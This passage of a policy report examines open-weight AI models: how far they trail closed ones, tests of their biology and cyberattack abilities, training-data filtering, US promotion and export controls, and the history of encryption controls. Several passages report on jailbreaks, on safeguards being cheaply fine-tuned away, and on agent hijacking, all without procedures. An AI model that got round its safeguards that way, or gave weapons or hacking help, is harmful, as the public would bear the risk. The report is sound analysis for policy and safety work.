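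How much danger an open model adds depends on what attackers can already get. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which stood in for what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. But a closed model's provider can catch people who try this. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it had banned and reported the accounts. An open model with the same test scores as Claude would therefore add some danger, because people could run it without that oversight.

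The baseline also rises with every release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and its scores for five Chinese open models show how this works:

| Released | Model | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 |
| Early April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |
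| Late April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |

No model in the table scored two points above the one before it, and Epoch's margins of error are wider than that, so a regulator who relied on marginal risk alone could have approved them all. Yet the scores rose by almost six points in nine months. For comparison, eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, not danger, but danger could also increase through a series of small steps.

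Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Competition between countries makes a rise in risk more likely. OpenAI defended gpt-oss by pointing to Chinese models, and a Chinese developer can now defend its own model by pointing to gpt-oss. Risk can keep rising this way even if both act in good faith.

This affects the duty to limit dangerous capabilities, whose illustrative clause forbids models that add substantially to "existing tools". Each release would add to those tools and so weaken the clause, unless the Council fixed the comparison at a date, such as the day it adopted the resolution. After a few years, though, a fixed date would make the rule forbid models that no longer gave anybody an advantage.

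### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, governments have about that long to prepare before a new ability becomes available to everyone without safeguards. Testers estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, did this for DeepSeek V4-Pro in May 2026. Epoch AI published its own average the same month. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed in July with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shortly afterwards. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber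 Capabilities* (2026). The most recent estimate, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, dates from 16 October.

| 2026 | Tester | What it tested | Lag | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks: cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months | Help with weapons |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open models from January to May, on its general index | 4 months on average | Closed models that developers had not released |
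| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Biology; networks with active defenders |
| 17 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on general and cyber benchmarks | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Whether its answers on sensitive biology were correct |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks | Not stated in months | Everything except cyber |
| 16 October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Everything except cyber |

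The estimates of four and eight months are closer than they look. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good as the older closed one. If the open model had to score higher, Epoch's figure would be six months. Epoch also expects its method to understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

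DeepSeek V4-Pro shows the same effect in a single model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included two that were not public, found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, took CAISI's results to mean that it is. Epoch's average lag had also risen slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025. AISI found that the gap had narrowed on cyber tasks, where it had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These results can all be right, since they cover different skills and periods.

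AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large advances in hacking that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Open models had not done so by July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the most serious form of control, which the leading models achieved in 20 cases on average.

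K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had left a route through it. But a year earlier, every model OpenAI tested had failed on the company's own simulated networks without hints. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they matched.

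The evidence of danger is more direct in hacking than in biology. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Epoch was listing it as an open-weight model two months later.

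Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 during the July attack. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because attackers change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. A resolution on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons might not cover hacking, so neither argument would settle a vote on it.

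The lag between open and closed models gives only indirect evidence about biology. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. CAISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If open models' ability in biology has kept pace with their general ability, they reached the level that worried OpenAI by the spring of 2026, and the reassurance that gpt-oss was "below High" no longer applies to the best of them.

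AISI said that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do badly on that test of safeguards but be of little use to an attacker.

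The closest recent evidence comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, described her team's tests of several open-weight models in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). The team found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was easy and cheap. She did not give scores or name the models in the interview. She stressed that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent.

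### What AI help did for novices in a laboratory

On paper, AI models already outperform specialists in some parts of biology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a virology test of 322 troubleshooting questions. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Novices who used AI scored only 28 per cent, so they did not benefit from much of the models' ability.

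Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether such help makes a difference in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with the internet alone. They registered their analysis plan before learning which results belonged to which group, so they could not choose a method to suit the outcome.

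Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Joe Torres, a co-author, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI slightly hindered people, to 2.62.

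So few people finished that the trial probably could not have detected an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can recognise wrong answers and knows how to carry out correct ones.

The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and closed models have improved a great deal since then. But if open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the best open models of early 2026 were about as capable as those in the trial. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about the danger of novices using those open models, but it is not evidence about Kimi K3 or later models.

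Guerra's team recommends several layers of defence because no single one will be enough. These include stronger safeguards on models, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for early signs of misuse, and being able to respond to an attack and trace who was behind it. Screening can stop someone whichever model they used, and it fits the controls on materials that Resolution 1540 already requires. A government that wanted to avoid a rule on open models could argue for screening in good faith.

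### Removing dangerous material before training

The main technical alternative to withholding weights is to filter hazardous documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material, and then publish the weights as usual. An attacker who removed the model's refusals would still have to teach it the missing knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how hard that is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data. They then tried to put the missing knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models showed the tenfold advantage over later defences described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

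Filtering protects best against someone who relies on the model's own knowledge, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or that it finds through a search tool. This is a serious gap. Many people now use models that search the web, and OpenAI's researchers found that web access accounted for part of the improvement in their modified gpt-oss.

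The experiment's results also may not hold for much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a model that size might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to remove.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests, so halving the data had no substantial effect, perhaps because a model can learn most of a subject from the half that remains. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to have reduced its biology data without making the model noticeably safer. This finding doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who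 removed the hazardous material much more thoroughly.

This would make a filtering rule hard to enforce. An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights which documents the developer left out of the training data, and so would have to examine that data or test the model as an attacker would. Guerra called tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but said it was unclear whether developers would ever achieve them.

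Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because the dangerous skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming, although Tencent has reduced the cyber functions of one of its open models. It is more promising for biology, where a developer can leave out a narrow body of hazardous knowledge and keep the rest of the subject. If the results hold for the largest models, Chinese developers could keep publishing their weights under a limit on biological capabilities, and Beijing would have much less reason to veto that limit.

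## America's campaign for its own open models

The American campaign began six months after DeepSeek published R1. On 23 July 2025 the White House issued its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended steps for federal agencies, and President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI. Only the plan mentions open models, but the largest programme to result from either came from the order, so the government has supported open weights less than its language suggests.

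### What the Action Plan asked for

AGORA's unofficial copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins its passage on open models with domestic reasons for supporting them: independence from a single provider, protection for sensitive data, and rigorous academic research.

The other reason is foreign policy. Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and the White House concluded that they therefore have "geostrategic value". It wanted leading open models "founded on American values". But it left the decision to publish with the developer and gave the government the job of creating a supportive environment, through five actions:

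| Recommended action | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Create markets where small buyers can get large-scale computing without long contracts | The standards institute NIST, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation, with industry |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software | The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme, with technology companies |
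| Prepare a permanent organisation to run that scheme | No agency named |
| Publish a new plan for federal AI research | The White House science office |
| Encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models | The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA |

None of the five pays or directs a company to publish a model. The first three would make computing easier to get, which helps start-ups equally whether or not they publish their weights. Only the last is specifically about open models, and it concerns American customers.

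Under President Biden, NTIA had already published a report favourable to open models, though it had much less power to set the agenda, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's endorsement was still unexpected, because some of its members worried that China was profiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

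The government has followed up unevenly. In August 2026 the White House science office published a national security strategy that names 15 critical areas of technology. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages, even among the 12 subfields under AI. This omission is weak evidence about policy on open models, because the office did not claim that its lists were complete and the strategy is largely concerned with military advantage. Stan noted that the office still had to publish a separate AI plan, which should be better evidence.

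The American government is helping to make an open model as well as praising the idea. On 7 August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science, and invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute models, data or further training. Arcee, an American start-up, leads the development of the first model, Genesis-Science-1, and scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed scientific material, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

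### An export programme for any kind of model

The export order, published as the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), told the Commerce Department to collect packages from groups of companies. Each package has to cover hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. Selected packages get priority access to federal loans, guarantees, equity investment, and political risk insurance. A group of agencies under the secretary of state coordinates this support. The order is meant to extend American leadership and reduce dependence on adversaries' technology, which packages of closed models can do as well as packages of open ones.

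The Commerce Department did not address open models until it wrote the program's rules, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The company that owns a model must normally be at least 51 per cent American. For an open-weight model, an American company can satisfy this condition by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting the model itself. A consortium could therefore offer a European open model if an American company did this work.

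The rules exclude open-weight models by developers from China and other "countries of concern". They are less clear about models that American companies have adapted from Chinese ones. This matters because some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that favours free markets.

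Companies submitted 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The department had by then renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a menu, and selected packages get faster export-control reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a buyer. In a second phase, which opens on 30 November, companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

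Salesforce's package, for example, runs AI agents on the company's own models and other developers' models through its cloud platform. The customer is buying a managed service, whether or not some of the models are open.

In June, before the selection, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft and not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If the approved deals do turn out to be of that kind, the count of 33 consortia will be a poor measure of how much influence Washington has gained.

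### What influence a maker has over a file it cannot withdraw

The claim that open models bring influence rests mostly on users staying with the model family they first adopt. A company that adapts a model writes software around it, trains staff to use it and buys chips that run it well, so when the next version comes out, staying with the same family is cheaper than switching. The maker's country gains customers for its chips, cloud services and paid models, and its engineers have more say in technical conventions. The Manhattan Institute argues that whoever supplies these models "shapes what the world builds on top".

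But nobody can withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and many users want open weights for that reason. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that the department's laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, keep one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on an outside API. The US government's order of June 2026 cut Anthropic's customers off from two models, but no government could cut off someone who had downloaded gpt-oss.

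American companies make the same argument for open weights. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, lists freedom from lock-in among the benefits. If open weights do prevent lock-in, a model's developer has little leverage over its users.

So the influence lasts only as long as the maker keeps publishing models that people want, because Rakuten can take its next base model from any country.

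Some influence is built into a model and remains when people download it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when testers ran downloaded copies in English. The Manhattan Institute also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The code result does not show that anyone intended the effect, and the institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. American models would likewise carry American assumptions, which is presumably part of what the White House meant by values.

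Open models bring the United States a modest gain, because it can also win foreign customers through closed services and chips, where American companies lead. They trail in open models. Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. China would lose this lead under a binding limit on open releases, while the United States would give up its hope of gaining one.

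### Who publishes in America, and who doesn't

Several American developers do publish open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 family that December. It has a clear motive, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips and Nvidia sells most of them. Meta's Llama models once led the field. The company released Llama 4 in April 2025 and followed it in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device.

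The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million to build open models for science. The institute's Olmo 3 models, released that November, have at most 32 billion parameters, little more than one per cent of Kimi K3's total. The Manhattan Institute found that in almost every month of 2026 the largest Chinese open release was bigger than the largest American one. Among models above 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases carry one of two standard permissive licences, against 29 per cent of American ones.

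Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, started the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025. He called for an American laboratory devoted to open models, with at least 10,000 advanced chips, to give researchers and companies an alternative to Chinese model families at both the top and the bottom of the range.

The companies best able to supply an American open model have strong reasons not to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by selling access to their best models, and a company that publishes its weights has to compete with every host that runs them. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers have struggled to raise capital because investors find this business less attractive. Keeping a model closed also lets a company monitor its use for misuse.

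Fear of distillation is another reason, and the Manhattan Institute thinks it partly explains why the leading companies don't publish even their older models. A provider can limit how much a customer collects through an API and can close suspicious accounts. With a published model, a rival can generate as much training material as it likes without the developer finding out. But keeping a model closed only partly protects it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3.

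This makes the July letter less significant than its list of signatories suggests. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their flagships closed, and Anthropic did not sign. The letter asks policymakers for computing power, shared training data and no "premature restrictions", but it does not commit any company to publishing anything.

### Paying for open models, or trading for them

In 2026 several writers proposed ways to change the companies' incentives. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models largely because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. As an incentive, it proposes using an antitrust safe harbour that the leading companies want from Congress, which would legally protect competitors that cooperate on security threats such as theft and distillation. Without it, rivals that share information about suspicious customers may be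 accused of collusion.

The institute would give the protection only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Companies that declined the protection would have no obligations, so the proposal would not ban any model or force any company to release one.

The institute admits that few models would qualify, because a model must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and not threaten its maker's intellectual property. If a model fails its tests and the company withholds it, customers lose the predictability that the bargain was meant to provide. But if everyone expects a release by a certain date, evaluators will be under pressure to pass the model. Lawmakers would also have to draw the safe harbour narrowly, because companies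 allowed to discuss security together have more opportunity to discuss prices.

Hedlin proposes that the government pay for open models through an advance market commitment. The government would announce criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to American developers whose open models met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. Hedlin thinks the program would need tens of billions of dollars. The commitment would make safety a condition of payment without a new regulator, but a developer that failed the criteria could still publish its model without the payment. Officials also might not write strict criteria if they are in a hurry to catch up with China.

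His other ideas are cheaper. Federal agencies could prefer American open models where they need to adapt a model or run it themselves, and companies with closed models could sell distillation rights to American developers of open ones. Buying those rights would probably be the quickest way to catch up. It would also shorten the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones.

### The case against public support

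Critics of open weights object to the state promoting models that nobody can recall once released. Hedlin agrees that released models can't be recalled, and he reports that some AI safety experts expect governments to ban open-weight models soon.

The objection is stronger if a subsidy works. OpenAI could defend gpt-oss partly by arguing that comparable models were already available. A developer that takes public money to overtake the best Chinese open models cannot make that argument, because the money is meant for publishing something better than what exists. The extra ability might lie in coding or translation and add no danger, but someone would have to check that for each model.

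Hedlin answers that open models will spread anyway, and will be Chinese if Americans stop building them. He argues that the United States has the researchers and computing power to develop better methods for removing dangerous abilities, and that others could then adopt these methods. This is a good argument about ordinary users, who might well switch to a safer model of equal quality. It is weaker on attackers, who would choose whichever model helped them most and would have another model to choose from.

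The same distinction applies to the test results that American advocates often quote. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. It also found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an AI agent, at least as well as any DeepSeek model. Resistance to hijacking protects the person running the model, but it does not protect the public from that person, who can fine-tune the refusals away.

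The signatories of the July letter reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This reply is more persuasive for hacking than for biology. A company can use a model to find and repair a flaw in its software before anyone exploits it, but protecting people from a pathogen is harder than updating software.

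The Department of Energy's initiative tests these arguments in practice because it covers biology, among other fields. The department acknowledges that models with open weights still need evaluations, audit logs and controls on use. It makes the institution running the model responsible for them, but someone who downloaded Genesis-Science-1 at home would have no such institution.

### Promotion, testing and the five duties

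The Action Plan promotes open models but also recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises. Neither measure would prevent a company from publishing weights. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, and the Manhattan Institute's bargain would make independent tests a condition of each release.

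The administration has been less willing to make testing compulsory. Its August 2026 framework exempted open models even from voluntary review. That month Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role", according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He also said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Other officials, however, have considered restricting open models, and Amodei has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed ones.

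Of the five duties, requiring a licence to publish would conflict most directly with this policy, because the state would then make a decision that the Action Plan leaves to the developer. Compulsory testing would conflict more with the administration's dislike of regulation than with its support for open models. A duty to punish misuse would not restrict open developers. American companies might welcome a duty to secure unreleased weights, because they already want help preventing theft.

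A limit on dangerous capabilities is harder to judge. Promoting American models does not require any of them to help with weapons, so a narrow limit could leave nearly all of the policy intact. Disputes would arise over biology models and over how much help counts as substantial.

Hedlin thinks stronger American open models would make international limits on such models easier to negotiate, because the United States and China would both be giving something up. If only China had strong open models, Beijing could dismiss an American proposal as a pretext for damaging its industry. But successful American open developers would also have a reason to lobby against limits, and nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

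The United States could also veto a licensing duty for reasons unrelated to open weights. In the Action Plan, the White House complained that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It favoured controls agreed among groups of allies over sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies.

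## American legal controls on models, 2025–2026

The US government promotes open models but has also restricted closed ones, mainly through export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides when a company needs a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. Its decisions, and a later White House plan for testing models, are better evidence of what the United States might accept from the Security Council than the Action Plan is, because officials had to choose which models to restrict.

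### The first control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

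The Bureau based the threshold on training compute because developers budget for it before training begins and because, for a given design, more compute generally produces a better model. Officials set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored the weights of models below that level around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would achieve nothing. They expected models above the threshold to make threats to national security considerably easier to carry out. They also admitted that compute was only a proxy and promised to consider better measures.

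The Bureau controlled weights but placed no new restrictions on APIs, where the provider's safeguards stay in place. Officials feared that a single theft of weights could give a terrorist group permanent use of an advanced model, so they planned to refuse most license applications.

| What a developer wanted to do | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Send a controlled model's weights to a company based in one of 18 allied countries or territories | No licence, if the recipient met security conditions |
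| Send them to a company based elsewhere abroad | A licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
| Sell access through an API | Nothing new |
| Publish the weights | No licence |
| Fine-tune a model that someone had already published | No licence, up to at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training |
| Export a closed model weaker than the best open one | No licence |

France and Britain were on the list of allies. China and Russia were in the group that American law already barred from advanced chips, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). The Bureau was therefore prepared to share the most advanced weights with only two of the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council.

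It also claimed authority over models that foreigners trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Simpson Thacher, a law firm, gives the example of a Chinese company that would need an American licence to give its own model to another Chinese company inside China. Washington would have struggled to enforce this. Yet the same company could have published the model worldwide without a licence.

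### Why the Bureau left open weights out

The Bureau gave practical reasons for not controlling open models. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the safety of open models, small companies could use them to build products such as translation software, and governments could examine them without asking the developer.

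Officials made this judgment about the models of January 2025 and did not promise to leave open weights alone permanently. They said they would keep watching the risks and consider what to do if these grew. The estimate of 7 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5 suggests that some leading Chinese open models were still well under the threshold a year later. The other half of the judgment has held up less well, because testers now put the best open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

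The Bureau also tied its control on closed models to the performance of open ones. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If the best published model performed as well as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and the Department of Energy were to judge which open model was strongest.

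The reasoning is based on marginal risk, since someone who can download a strong model has no need to steal a weaker one. But the Bureau did not limit the comparison to American models, so a release by DeepSeek or Moonshot could have ended controls on the weights of weaker American closed models. As open models improved, the rule would have covered only closed models a few months ahead of them.

Open models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, so officials who relied on public benchmarks would probably have overrated the best open model and exempted some closed models that were more capable than it.

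The rule also let a developer publish its weights to everybody, including terrorist groups, even though it would probably be refused a licence to sell them to one company in Brazil. Few companies would publish their weights, because they would be giving away a very expensive product. But this meant that the control depended on developers having a commercial reason to keep their models closed.

### A rescission that left the text in place

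The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Bureau said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Its officials told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised both a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

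The National Law Review found in the summer of 2026 that the formal notice had never been published. The control on weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, along with the claim over models trained abroad on American chips. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule the department should have sent to Congress. Some lawyers nevertheless write as if the control no longer existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the category for model weights as something the Biden rule would have created and the Trump administration withdrew.

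The National Law Review's account is more convincing, partly because government documents support it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) official record of the rule lists its rescission as an item on the regulatory agenda. A later plan described a replacement that "will formally rescind" the old framework, to be issued by 30 September 2026 and take effect without prior public comment. The Bureau sent a draft for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. According to the National Law Review, Commerce could revive the control on weights without making a new rule.

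The rescission is weak evidence that the Trump administration objects to controlling weights. Chip makers had campaigned against the rule mainly because it capped how much computing power most countries could buy. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to nine conditions. One condition requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Officials were therefore still willing to control weights when they could make it a condition of exporting chips.

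### Why published technology escapes export law

The exemption for open weights relied on an older exclusion for published information. The export regulation (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*) excludes unclassified technology or software from controls if the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is one way to meet this test. The Harvard Law Review essay connects the exclusion to the constitutional protection of free speech, because a government that required licenses for published information would be deciding what people may read.

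Most open-weight models clearly count as published, because the MIT licence lets anyone copy them. Kimi K3's status is less clear, because large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement. That condition restricts commercial use more than copying, so K3 would probably still count as published, though a government that wanted to control it could argue otherwise.

The exclusion has two exceptions. One covers certain files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun, and the other covers encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Encryption is the closest precedent for AI models, because the United States tried for years to control a piece of software that people could copy for free.

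### What happened to controls on encryption

In the 1990s the American government feared that strong encryption would help terrorists, criminals and foreign armies hide their communications. It limited exports partly by the length of the key, measured in bits. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper has to try. Key length, like training compute, was a simple number on which officials could base a licence. From 1996 they allowed exports of stronger products that included a way to recover the key, but companies were reluctant to sell such products and customers were reluctant to buy them.

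The United States relaxed its key-length limits on encryption exports twice in less than nine months. On 31 December 1998 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products almost anywhere, and stronger ones to banks, medical organisations and online merchants in selected countries (Bureau of Export Administration, *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, 2000). In *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), the White House announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to private customers in all but seven countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism.

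Commercial competition was a large part of the reason. A press report from the time, reprinted in the home-cinema magazine Widescreen Review, called the change an enormous concession to technology companies that would help them compete abroad. Law enforcement and national security officials had opposed it. Attorney General Janet Reno said on the day that the policy "will mean that more terrorists and criminals will use encryption", and the White House said it would ask Congress for $80 million over four years to help the FBI break coded messages, according to another report in Widescreen Review. Companies and some members of Congress complained that Commerce's draft of the detailed rules was still too strict, and the department delayed it to consider their objections.

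The final rule appeared on 14 January 2000. Commerce also took account of open-source software, whose programmers publish the code for others to use and change. The text reproduced in EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* treated encryption source code separately if people could get it without paying a licensing fee. In October the department extended the relaxation to free, publicly available compiled programs (Federal Register, 2000). Exporters still had to notify the government.

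Commerce went further in 2011, when it removed some publicly available encryption software from the regulations. It explained that anyone could already download such programs, so ending control over them would have "no effect on export control policy" (quoted in Visual Compliance, *publicly available mass market encryption software*, 2011). In 2025 the Biden administration gave much the same reason for not controlling AI models that were freely available abroad.

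The encryption precedent suggests that industrial interests can defeat a security control. Officials who believed that encryption would lead to deaths lost the argument, partly because American companies were losing sales. The controls also faced a legal challenge. In May 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in Bernstein v. United States that requiring a license to publish encryption source code violated free speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court could settle the question.

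In January 2000 the government gave up some of its controls on encryption but kept its review of products before sale, its reporting requirements, and its right to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies. The Bureau of Industry and Security still counts posting encryption code on a public website as an export unless the person posting it takes precautions against foreign access or meets the conditions for public code. American export law therefore makes a control on publishing possible, even if the government seldom wants one.

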